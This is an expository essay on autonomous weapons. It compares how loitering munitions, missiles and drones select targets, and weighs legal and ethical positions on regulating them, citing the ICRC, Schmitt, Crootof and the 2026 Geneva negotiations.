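Operators can launch the Harpy without knowing where any radar is, so they choose only the category of target. Its target profile is unusually good because the signal it detects is what makes an air-defence radar worth attacking. A bus cannot match the profile, because the receiver registers only radar signals. But the signal carries no information about what stands beside the radar, so a radar on a hilltop and an identical one in a village street produce the same match.

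CNAS (2014), a Washington think tank, noted that states could have built weapons that find their own targets decades earlier, and asked why so few had. Part of the answer is that Germany, Britain and the United States all cancelled loitering munitions that were meant to attack autonomously. They did so partly for technical reasons and cost, and partly, SIPRI found, because of controversy over letting machines select targets.

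The American project was LOCAAS, a small flying munition that could travel 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers that matched its library. It passed its tests, but Work says Pentagon leaders worried about it attacking the wrong targets, especially as the search area or time grew. A radio link would have let operators intervene but would have raised the cost and given the enemy something to jam.

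In 2017 SIPRI found only four operational loitering munitions that could find and attack targets without help after launch, all Israeli. Three of these, including the Harpy NG and the related Harop, also had a mode that let an operator watch through the munition's sensors and abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. Azerbaijan reportedly used that mode when its Harops hit six Armenian targets in April 2016, including a bus carrying volunteers.

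Outsiders have difficulty checking which mode a crew used. For *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, Watts and Bode (2023) had to compile their information on 24 loitering munitions from open material, including manufacturers' brochures and press releases. Such sources give a decent idea of what a weapon can do but are poor evidence of how soldiers use it.

### Brimstone

Britain's Brimstone missile, which entered service in 2005, was designed to destroy columns of tanks. The aircrew assigns an area and a type of target, and checks that the area contains no civilians or friendly troops. After launch, nobody can intervene, and the missile's radar scans the ground for armoured vehicles. SIPRI reports that the radar images are sharp enough for the missile to reject cars, buses and buildings. Missiles fired together can spread their attacks so that they do not all hit the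 same tank.

Identifying targets by radar profile was of little use in Afghanistan. The Taliban had no tanks and travelled as civilians did, on foot, on motorcycles and in pickup trucks, so radar could not be used to distinguish them from civilians. British rules of engagement also required a person to identify the target and stay in control of the attack. In 2008 the manufacturer, MBDA, therefore began to convert existing missiles under an urgent order.

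The converted missile, Dual-Mode Brimstone, can also follow a laser spot. The aircrew or a soldier on the ground points a laser at one vehicle and holds it there until impact. If a child runs into the road, the operator can move the spot to empty ground and the missile will follow.

The Brimstone missile is semi-autonomous when guided by laser and can be autonomous in its radar mode. In September 2011 British aircraft fired about two dozen of them at a group of armoured vehicles near Sebha in Libya. The crews had chosen the group, so even this attack was closer to the use of a CBU-105 than to a Harpy's search.

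The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017) lists loitering munitions as the only offensive weapons known to find and attack targets by themselves, but SIPRI's survey likens the Brimstone missile's search of an area to that of a loitering munition.

SIPRI describes a similar approach in Norway's Naval Strike Missile. Its operators use photographs of ships to create a library of silhouettes and three-dimensional infrared models, and the missile compares these with what its infrared camera detects. The manufacturer, Kongsberg, puts the chance of accidentally attacking a civilian ship at close to zero. Kongsberg has a commercial interest in that estimate, but anyone with access to the library can at least inspect the models.

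### Profiles learned from images

A profile is much harder to inspect when software has learned it. Engineers train a neural network on many images with labels such as "tank" and "lorry", using a program that adjusts the network's internal numbers until it classifies most of them correctly. The trained network then gives each new image a score. Nobody has written down what a tank looks like, and the network may rely on something irrelevant, such as the mud around the tanks in most of the training images.

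Rafael, an Israeli manufacturer, added software of this kind to its SPICE-250 glide bomb in 2019. According to Sari, who relies on the company's statements, the software learns the features of a target type before the strike. Near the target area, the bomb compares its camera images with those features. In standard use, the pilot selects the target type and assigns each bomb a particular target, which makes the weapon semi-autonomous. If the bomb cannot find that target, the user's policy determines whether it may attack another. Rafael has mentioned automatic selection of a second target as a possible upgrade.

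Sari also considers such a weapon searching an area for several types of vehicle, ranking what it found and attacking. The person would have chosen only the categories, and a learned profile would be a less direct guide than the Harpy's library because a vehicle's appearance only stands in for what makes it a lawful target. *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Sari's shorter version of the argument, points out that a person may be right that rocket launchers are military objectives even if the object in front of the sensor is an ice-cream van.

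How often a weapon mistakes other vehicles for its targets depends on the surroundings as well as the software. Suppose a valley contains 10 tanks and 1,000 other vehicles, and the software recognises 90 per cent of tanks but mistakes 1 per cent of other vehicles for tanks. It will mark 9 tanks and 10 other vehicles, so more than half of its matches will be wrong. A stricter threshold might cut the mistakes to 1 in 1,000 but recognise only 70 per cent of the tanks, which would give 7 tanks and 1 other vehicle. If scouts have instead found a column of 10 tanks and 5 lorries in the desert, even the original threshold would mark a lorry only about once in 20 attacks. The area that a person chooses can therefore matter more than the quality of the software.

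### Drones that lose their radio link

In Ukraine, both armies use large numbers of small drones that an operator flies into a target using live video. Jammers near the target often cut the link in the last moments of the flight, so in 2025 and 2026 both sides fitted many drones with terminal guidance, which takes over for the final approach.

The operator marks an object in the video, and a small computer on the drone follows that patch of the image and steers towards it, even if the link fails. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. Estimates from 2025 put the success rate at 10 to 20 per cent for hand-flown drones and 70 to 80 per cent for drones with such aids.

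A person has chosen the particular target, so these drones are semi-autonomous. The tracker doesn't need to classify the object. The Javelin anti-tank missile, which Deptula cites as a fire-and-forget weapon, has worked on much the same principle since the 1990s. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz says that people who worry about AI in weapons often overlook how much autonomy existing weapons have. That is a fair point about terminal guidance, but the operator of a jammed drone can no longer call off the attack if someone walks into view, and the tracker may drift to a similar object nearby.

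The change is more significant when the drone also finds the target. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that searches for and selects targets with onboard software. If this is accurate, the V2U's operators pick only the category of target. However, the description comes from Russia's opponent in the war and does not establish how often the drone attacks without an operator's approval. There is similar doubt about the Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya in 2020. A United Nations panel credited them with a "fire, forget and find" capability, but Sari notes that the panel's account does not make clear which steps the drones performed by themselves.

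The table compares the families. Many of the times and areas are approximate, and several depend on settings that the crew chooses.

| Weapon | What it attacks | What a person chooses | Time at large | Area covered | Can people recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence mine | Ships that match its magnetic, sound or pressure settings | Category | Months or longer | The water close to the mine | No |
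| CAPTOR | Hostile submarines | Category | Months | About 150 km² | No |
| Early homing torpedo | Ships or submarines, by sound | Usually the particular target | About 16 to 24 minutes | Along a run of 9 to 14 km | No, but crews can stop many modern ones by wire |
| Anti-radiation missile | Radars that are transmitting | Usually the particular radar | Minutes | Around a known radar, or a wider search area | No |
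| CBU-105 | Vehicles | A specific group | Under a minute | About 0.07 km² | No |
| LOCAAS (never fielded) | Missile launchers and other types in its library | Category | Limited by fuel | About 160 km² | No |
| Harpy | Radars in its library | Category | 2.5 hours; 9 for the Harpy NG | The area set before launch | Only newer versions, in supervised mode |
| Brimstone, radar mode | Armoured vehicles | Category or a specific group | Minutes at most | The area set before launch | No |
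| Brimstone, laser mode | Whatever the laser marks | The particular target | Minutes at most | One spot | The operator can move the laser away |
| SPICE-250 | Types of target it has learned | The particular target in standard use | Minutes | Around the assigned target | Only under human supervision |
| Drone with terminal guidance | The object marked in the video | The particular target | Seconds after the link fails | The last few hundred metres | Not after the link fails |

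## The view that existing law is enough

People who hold this view claim that international law does not forbid autonomous weapons as a class, and that the general rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions can govern these weapons without a new treaty. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, agrees that the weapons are lawful but still wants new rules. Cook recommends that states require "meaningful human control" over every weapon, but calls that standard useless until somebody works out what it means in practice.

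### Lawful weapons, unlawful uses

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and predicted that they could not comply with the law of war. Michael Schmitt, who headed the international law department at the US Naval War College, wrote the best-known reply. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013) argued that the report confused weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of lawful weapons.

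Besides indiscriminate weapons, the law forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Autonomy does not change the suffering a weapon causes, because a bullet does the same damage whether a soldier or a machine fires it. As for indiscriminate weapons, Schmitt argues that even a weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier may be lawful, because "not every battlespace contains civilians or civilian objects". He compares such a weapon to the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in 1991. They were too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city, so firing them at cities was unlawful, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert.

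Whether a weapon is lawful depends on its intended use. A weapon meant for attacking people in cities is unlawful from the start if it cannot distinguish fighters from civilians. A weapon without that ability must have a limit that keeps it away from civilians, such as a short range, a programmed boundary or a time limit.

Proportionality is harder, because a machine would have to judge how much military advantage an attack brings. Schmitt suggests that people could set a very low limit on civilian harm in advance for each type of target, such as a tank. The software might raise the limit if it found many tanks together, since destroying each one would then matter more. Officers would adjust the limits as the war changed. Schmitt admits that choosing the limits would be very subjective, but commanders' judgments now are subjective too.

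The argument relies mainly on the duty to take precautions. An attacker must choose the weapon that endangers civilians least, if it achieves the same result without significant extra risk to the attacker's own side. An officer therefore may not send an autonomous weapon if a remotely piloted one would meet those conditions and endanger civilians less.

The same rule can also favour an autonomous system. It may have better sensors than a crewed aircraft, carry non-lethal weapons that the aircraft lacks, or make better decisions in a very dangerous place. Under a ban, commanders could then lawfully use a more harmful weapon instead. Schmitt accepted in 2013 that nobody could yet tell whether autonomous weapons would cause less harm, and thought it irresponsible to ban them before finding out.

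### The argument from weapons already in service

Schmitt called a ban premature because "no such weapons have even left the drawing board". He could write this only because he left out ship guns and put operator-supervised systems such as Patriot in a separate group. In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) counts any weapon that can select and engage targets by itself as autonomous, even if its crew never uses that ability. Her definition therefore includes Phalanx, the Harpy, and Russian and Chinese mines that release torpedoes. States have used such weapons for years with little criticism, and she concludes that "such weapons as a class are not inherently unlawful".

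One lawful example is enough to support the inference, and Crootof gives several. The Harpy detects only radar signals, so it can comply with the rule of distinction when used in the right place. A commander can assess proportionality before launching a missile with a short flight time, provided they consider what might change during the flight.

States have not treated the weapons as unlawful after errors either. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, which carried Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner. States kept buying Aegis, and Crootof notes that even the most vocal critics of autonomous weapons have not called such systems unlawful in themselves.

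She also uses current practice against the Martens clause argument. Campaigners cite a 2013 survey in which 68 per cent of Americans who had an opinion opposed fully autonomous weapons. The question described weapons that choose targets and fire with nobody "in the loop", and did not mention any limits on what they could attack. She thinks people might have answered differently about a weapon with programmed constraints, which is plausible, though nobody had surveyed them on this.

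Crootof writes that in 2015 states could not lawfully send autonomous weapons on long missions or into unknown surroundings, because no commander could foresee enough to take responsibility for the assessment. She also thinks opponents would do better to ask whether a machine can recognise a wounded soldier, although this objection applies only to weapons aimed at people.

Her evidence supports the claim that the weapons are lawful, but she does not think existing law is enough. She argues that if states do nothing, whatever armies happen to do will gradually become the rule. A ban seems unlikely to her, since states rarely give up weapons that work and have no substitute. She proposes a general treaty to which states could add detailed protocols as the technology develops.

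### Bombs that cannot tell civilians from soldiers

Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Texas National Security Review), answers the objection that machines cannot reliably recognise civilians by arguing that the law has never required this of a weapon: "A rifle does not discriminate." Wood places the duty on the people who attack, who must know what their weapon does badly and use it accordingly.

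Wood imagines an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians inside and an office block next door. The headquarters is important enough that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would recognise the soldiers by their uniforms, but would probably also shoot three to five civilians, because its software sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. He concludes that the attacker would be legally required to use the drone.

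The obvious objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, while the drone picks the cleaner out and shoots. Wood answers that the attacker directs either weapon at the same headquarters. In his view, the drone is not an agent, so it cannot "attack" anyone in the legal sense and only carries out a process that a person started. In the acknowledgements, he calls a core contention of the article controversial.

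The comparison with the bomb is persuasive if those are the only two options, because more people survive with the drone. But the example leaves out a third option, a squad of soldiers, who would rarely mistake a mop for a rifle. It also assumes that the attacker knows the drone's error rate inside a building it has never entered. An officer might extend the same reasoning to a whole district, releasing the drones over it and calling it the target. Additional Protocol I rules this out by forbidding bombardments that treat clearly separate military objectives in a town as one, but it does not define how large a single objective may be.

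### What five governments argue

Few governments make the case as Schmitt does. Their reasons differ a good deal, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a September 2026 meeting at which states prepared for the November review conference. The meeting took place a few days after the Geneva expert group adopted its report.

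Russia comes closest to saying that existing law needs no additions. Its delegate told the meeting that international humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that Russia saw no convincing argument for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions". The delegate also said such weapons can significantly reduce the harm done in war. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes, which would leave other states little basis for complaint.

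The United States, by contrast, wants the expert group to do more work on the rules by spelling out how existing law applies to these weapons and when a state must review a modified system again. It proposed a mandate of several years with more meetings, subgroups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The American delegate also discussed what it would take to draft "an instrument", without saying whether it should be binding. In November 2025, however, the United States had joined Russia in voting against a General Assembly resolution that looked ahead to negotiations.

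Türkiye's main concern is to avoid accepting new obligations by accident. On the day the report was adopted, its delegate said that the word "must" in the text refers only to duties that each state already has, according to the United Nations transcript. In Türkiye's view, the references to control and human judgement set no new standard and do not require "constant direct human control". Türkiye also said that joining the consensus did not mean accepting the text as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. It opposes using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty, and it does not want the report to hinder its arms industry or oblige anyone to share source code.

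India worries about stigma and asked that any framework leave room for legitimate research and development. It also asked that nobody set up a rival process outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and reminded the meeting that states face different security threats. It supports further deliberation and would like states to compare how they apply the agreed elements at home.

Israel, which makes the Harpy and Iron Dome, was much briefer. It praised the convention as the right forum and stressed that the report does not prejudge the nature of any future instrument. These are points about procedure, and it would be a stretch to infer a full legal theory from them.

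These governments are also not all bound by the same law. Schmitt and Wood both quote Additional Protocol I at length, but of the five only Russia has joined it. Customary law binds the other four, and Schmitt considers most of the relevant rules customary. In its statement, however, Türkiye declined to acknowledge that the report's formulations reflect settled custom. A state has to say which rules it accepts before it can show that existing law is enough.

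### How the United States applies the view

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every shot. It sorts weapons into those that can go through the ordinary process and those that need approval from senior officials. The 2012 version, which Schmitt quotes, exempted three groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons, as long as those on uncrewed platforms don't start choosing new targets when they lose their radio link;
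- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets";
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-physical means against equipment, such as jamming a radar.

Phalanx and Patriot do not need senior approval because they fall under the exemption for local defence. The CBU-105 bomb is also exempt, as a semi-autonomous weapon, but a weapon like the Harpy would need approval.

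Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before forces field it. In 2012 they were the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must be satisfied that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and that the weapon will finish its attack within the intended time or, if it can't, stop or ask for instructions. They also need a legal review and evidence from realistic tests, including tests of what an enemy might do to the weapon. The deputy secretary can waive most of these conditions when there is an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

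The 2023 revision kept this structure. It gave the chairman's role to the vice chairman and extended the defensive exemption from senior approval to operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Another revision was pending in 2026. The directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress, but it must notify the defence committees.

The directive shows how a large military puts this view into practice, though the military did not rely on general rules alone. The directive exempts the uses with the longest record and subjects most others to extra checks that no treaty requires.

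### Missiles, people and towns

Some autonomous weapons can be used lawfully, such as a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. But this is an easier case than many others, because a missile cannot surrender or be wounded, and no civilian object over the open sea looks much like one.

Crootof's closest example of an autonomous weapon used against people is the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that South Korea has reportedly placed along its border with the North. She argues that it could lawfully fire by itself in parts of the demilitarised zone where everyone present is presumably a fighter. But by her own account people still made the decision to fire, so its deployment is not an example of autonomous use. The presumption is also doubtful, because North Korean soldiers have crossed the zone on foot to defect.

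Iron Dome and land-based Phalanx guns have defended populated places for years, and their users have had to consider where the debris falls. But these systems target rockets and shells already in flight, so this experience does not extend to a weapon that searches streets for vehicles or fighters.

Defenders can reply that they don't need a precedent because the general rules have always covered new weapons. Wood thinks software can already recognise uniforms, raised hands and white flags well enough for some missions. This is a respectable reply, but defenders who make it can no longer rely on past practice to justify the disputed uses. Their case then depends on what a given weapon can do and whether officers will keep it within its limits.

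### What silence shows

In 2018 the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, concluded that a state's failure to react to a practice can be evidence that the state accepts it as law. This applies only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

The case that states have accepted Phalanx by their silence is fairly strong. Navies have displayed it openly since 1980, and any government that thought it illegal could have said so. The case is weaker for weapons with several modes. Crootof herself points out that only the users know whether such a weapon is running autonomously, and states can hardly accept a practice that they cannot see. Türkiye has also insisted that its vote for a text is not acceptance of law, which is a reason to be cautious about treating another state's silence as acceptance.

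Defenders' case does not depend much on states' silence, however. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice looked for a rule that prohibited them and did not require states to show a rule that allowed them. If the same approach applies here, those who say autonomous weapons are already illegal must identify a rule that prohibits them, and forty years without protest about ship guns makes that harder.

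States can change the law on weapons that have long been in use. Armies openly laid anti-personnel mines for most of the twentieth century before most states agreed in 1997 to ban them. Governments are also no longer silent about autonomous weapons. Only a few called for a ban at the 2014 talks, but in September 2026, according to Ireland's delegate in the UN transcript, a majority of the convention's parties called for negotiations on an instrument. Most of them were not objecting to ship guns. Austria complained that, without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way.

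## The view that they are acceptable only within set limits

People who hold this view accept that ship guns and radar-hunting munitions have a tolerable record, but they attribute this to how armed forces have used them. They want states to make those practices binding before armed forces abandon them. The ICRC has called for such rules since 2021, and its December 2025 position paper gives the fullest reasoning.

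Armed forces have kept these weapons to military targets, places without civilians and supervised operation. They have sometimes also put up barriers to keep people out, and many of the weapons are fixed in place. Even so, the ICRC does not call this use safe. A weapon can strike the wrong thing because of a fault, a hacker or an enemy's decoy, and all of these are more likely in war.

Except for mines, no specific treaty rule requires these conditions, and the ICRC sees them loosening. It points to investment in swarms, in artificial intelligence for targeting, and in offensive weapons such as loitering munitions, which widen the range of targets and places of use. This investment is better evidence of where armies are heading than of what they already do. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, that activists knew of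 some cases of drones striking independently but of no widespread use.

### The limits and the harm each should prevent

The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature. This limit is meant to prevent attacks on objects that have returned to civilian use since the weapon was activated. It would also reduce the risk of mistaking civilian objects for military ones. A merchant ship is unlikely to match the sonar profile of a submarine, but a profile of utility trucks taken over by an army will also match trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

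Limits on duration and area address a different problem, which is that an officer's assessment goes out of date. If civilian vehicles turn up at the same steady rate in every square kilometre, the average number a weapon meets is proportional to the area it searches multiplied by the time it spends searching. For a munition that searches 10 square kilometres for half an hour, that product is 5 square-kilometre-hours. For one that searches 100 square kilometres for nine hours, it is 900, so the second munition would meet, on average, 180 times as many civilian vehicles.

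A cap on the number of attacks is meant to stop the weapon from going beyond what the officer assessed beforehand. Under the proportionality rule, the ICRC says, an officer may count the military advantage of several strikes together only if they belong to one attack with defined limits. Strikes on the radars of a single air-defence system would meet that condition. A weapon that goes on striking whatever matches its profile could kill civilians while attacking targets that no longer have much military value. The cap also limits how many times the weapon can repeat the same mistake.

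One possible limit is to use the weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, to prevent incidental deaths and damage. In cities, damage may spread well beyond the explosion, for example when a strike on a power line cuts power to a hospital.

As far as feasible, a person must also be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. Existing law obliges attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, which they can hardly do without a way to stop the weapon. If supervision is not feasible, the ICRC wants the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself, so that it does not stay dangerous after it no longer has a military purpose, as mines often do.

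Treaties have set limits of this kind before. In 1907 states agreed that unanchored contact mines must become harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control. The 2008 convention on cluster munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions from its ban if each submunition detects and engages a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. This exemption limits the number of attacks by a weapon that finds its own targets.

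### The two prohibitions

The ICRC would ban outright any autonomous weapon whose functioning and effects its user cannot understand, predict and explain. The ban is meant to prevent indiscriminate attacks, since using such a weapon is "tantamount to blind firing". It would also cover the use of a well-understood weapon in conditions its users do not understand, such as fog in which no one has tested its sensors.

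How much the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would prohibit depends on how one reads its paper. The legal analysis focuses mainly on software that can change its behaviour after an attack has begun, and on swarms whose members interact in unforeseen ways. But the final list of proposals gives weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as an example of those likely to be unpredictable. Read broadly, that could include a bomb with image recognition software that engineers trained and then froze before the flight. Such software is hard to inspect, but a state can test it, and it will behave the same way in the next test. A treaty would have to settle whether the ban covers such software, because many new weapons contain it.

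The other ban covers weapons that target people, because a machine may not recognise that someone is a civilian, wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed text that would forbid weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that otherwise represents people. The first part closely follows the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. The paper also raises a risk outside war, that police forces or criminals might acquire the weapons. Human rights law allows the police to use force only when absolutely necessary, and a weapon acting on a stored profile would be unlikely to meet that condition.

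### What existing law already requires

Some of these limits may already follow from the law. In 2021 Vincent Boulanin, Laura Bruun and Netta Goussac of SIPRI concluded that existing rules require people who develop and use autonomous weapons to be able to foresee whether a weapon's effects would break the law, and to use it in a way that complies. They said those people must also be able to trace what the weapon did back to whoever is responsible. The researchers found that states still disagreed about how much human involvement this takes, and urged them to clarify it.

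On this analysis, limits on time and area serve mostly to make a weapon's effects foreseeable. Nobody can foresee the effects of a weapon that searches a province for vehicles for a week. The same reasoning supports a ban on unpredictable weapons. It gives weaker support for a ban on weapons that target people, or objects temporarily in military use, because an officer might know enough about a particular place to foresee the result. Even the ICRC, which doubts that such attacks can be lawful, does not say that the law always forbids them. In its August 2026 paper, it described the prohibitions and restrictions it wants as "additional and complementary" to existing law.

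### What the Geneva group agreed

The report that the Geneva expert group adopted by consensus in September 2026 accepts part of this programme. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised it a few days later, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Besides the characterization in paragraph 25, the group affirmed that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons, along with related prohibitions. It agreed that control and human judgement are needed to ensure the law is followed, and specified how people are to exercise them. It also agreed on measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and on responsibility and accountability.

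The draft's structure resembles what the ICRC wants. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Switzerland's delegate asked that the text keep a "two-tier approach" that prohibits some systems and regulates others. The American delegate said that the draft seemed to handle this well, and that the main remaining work was to state the law accurately.

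The content is less substantial than that of the group's December 2025 working draft. The table compares the two and includes the July 2026 draft where relevant.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | What happened by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | States should restrict use to "military objects" | Missing from the July draft |
| Ethics | Assessment should include "due regard for ethical considerations" | Cut |
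| Manufacture and transfer | States shall refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Cut on 3 September |
| Design and development | States must take the prohibitions and measures into account at these stages | References cut |
| Which law | International law, "in particular" international humanitarian law | Only international humanitarian law, according to Human Rights Watch |
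| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Not mentioned in these words | Required in the July draft, then cut |

The restriction to military objects was weaker than it sounds, because it was in a list of things that states "should" do and did not use the usual legal term, "military objectives". The ICRC read the clause as a limit to objectives that are military by nature, but a state could have argued that a requisitioned truck was a military object too. In August the ICRC asked the group to restore the limit and add the ban on targeting people. In den Bosch mentioned neither when he presented the revised draft on 3 September.

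The ICRC did not name the states that wanted the restriction removed. Human Rights Watch blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for several of the September cuts, including the one on ethics. Austria's delegate complained more generally that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations transcript.

In den Bosch dropped the paragraph on manufacture and transfer and left the matter to future negotiations. In the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the cut.

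Some delegations did not regard "predictability" as an agreed legal term, so the chair tried to save the requirement by clarifying it. According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted text left it out. The chair's summary keeps only a requirement that people can understand the use and expected effects of these weapons in different circumstances. This is a loss for the ICRC, which had called the deleted wording essential to meaningful human control.

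### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties begin negotiating a binding instrument. In September Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. By November around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to a Reuters report relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

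According to a Guardian report relayed by Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, Russia led the resistance and stalled from the first day, while American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept. The position of the larger European states is less clear, because the same account lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement but also says that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one.

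The convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision. Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed to work on an instrument for two more years, with 2028 as the target. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. WFTV reported the word as "elaborate". The parties have left open whether the instrument will be binding.

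The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under international humanitarian law and which they can regulate. This is broadly the ICRC's approach, but it lacks the deadline set by the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General, who had called for negotiations on binding rules to conclude by 2026. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed the mandate as a significant step forward (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but acknowledged that one could see the glass as half empty. Campaigners called the mandate "watered-down".

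### Do the limits add anything?

Russia and Türkiye see no need for rules beyond existing law. Any limit in a new treaty would either repeat that law or take away a lawful means of fighting.

The ICRC accepts that these limits largely repeat existing law, since it says a rigorous weapons review should already lead a state to impose many of them. It still wants them written down because states draw different conclusions from the same rules. At the Geneva talks, for example, every delegation accepted that international humanitarian law applies, but they could not agree on whether it requires a weapon to be predictable.

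The complaint that the limits would forbid useful weapons is harder to answer. The ICRC's list would bar use where civilians are present and contains no exception for defences such as Iron Dome, whose automatic mode protects towns. A tank that uses Trophy in an inhabited street would break the same rule. States could exempt systems that only intercept incoming projectiles, much as the Pentagon's directive exempts defensive systems from senior approval. This would be sensible, because the ICRC's concern about loosening limits is mostly about weapons sent out to look for targets. The general rules on proportionality and precautions would still have to cover the danger from falling debris.

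### Do they allow too much?

Critics on the other side can object that the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would still let these weapons kill people, because it depends on what triggers the weapon. A munition that recognises tanks would remain lawful, although it kills the crew and would not detect that they were about to surrender. Most states accepted a similar compromise when they banned anti-personnel mines but not mines aimed at vehicles. The ICRC defends the distinction by arguing that a tank stays a military objective far more reliably than a person stays a lawful target. This is a good argument about the risk of error, but it will not satisfy anyone who objects to a machine selecting whom to kill.

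The limits also have gaps. Supervision is required only as far as feasible, so a state could declare it infeasible whenever an enemy jams the radio link. The ICRC's fallback, self-destruction, would shorten the danger but would not stop a wrong attack in the meantime. According to the United Nations transcript, Armenia told the September meeting that it would have liked the text to address transfers of these weapons and the risk of their diversion to other users. The ICRC's five limits on use do not cover transfers or diversion either.

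Landmines are the most worrying precedent for this view. States restricted them in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, but a year later most states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines altogether. The ICRC concludes that it is better to prohibit the worst weapons before armies depend on them, as states did with certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995. But a drone that could hunt infantry without a radio link would be valuable to any army that faces jamming or is short of soldiers, so states may be much less willing to give it up than they were to give up those weapons.

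## The view that no machine should choose whom to kill

People who hold this view think a machine must never determine who dies, even if the victim is an enemy soldier whom the law allows people to kill. Better software would not satisfy them, because they object to how the decision to kill is made as well as to mistakes. They give several reasons, which have different consequences for ship guns, torpedoes and mines.

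### Decisions that only people may make

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), Asaro, a philosopher of technology who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues roughly as follows:

1. Killing in war is legitimate only if someone makes an informed and considered decision about the lives at stake, every time.
2. Only a responsible human being can make that decision or take over the authority to make it.
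3. An autonomous weapon starts an attack without such a decision.
4. Therefore nobody may give a machine the authority to start lethal force, and states should prohibit weapons that work this way.

Asaro argues that a human must make the decision to kill because the law of war needs constant interpretation. Under ICRC guidance, for example, civilians lose their protection during an act that is likely to cause enough harm, causes it directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. Applying that guidance requires understanding other people's intentions. He also compares killing in war with a trial, where defendants have a right to question the rules and appeal to human understanding. A program that replaced the judge would take that right away even if its verdicts were good.

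A general can delegate authority to a captain because the captain can also bear responsibility, and the general must still oversee what the captain does. A machine can't bear responsibility, so Asaro thinks no one can delegate authority to it. If software ever distinguishes civilians from soldiers better than people do, he would have it advise the soldier who decides whether to attack.

Asaro responds to the objection that soldiers under fire hardly deliberate either. He argues that people make allowances for soldiers under pressure, but that those allowances are not the standard for a good decision. He considers it irresponsible to design systems that make such pressure more likely.

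In a 2013 report to the United Nations Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote that a person has to decide to use lethal force and take moral responsibility for each death. He argued that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over life and death. Heyns called this an overriding consideration, because if it is wrong in principle for machines to decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence can make it right. He also pointed out that soldiers, though capable of depravity, sometimes show more mercy than the law requires, which a machine built to meet the legal minimum would never do.

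This view is usually called the argument from dignity. It holds that if a weapon kills someone because a sensor reading matched a stored pattern, nobody has considered what that person's life was worth. Heyns cited a comparison of such killing to exterminating vermin.

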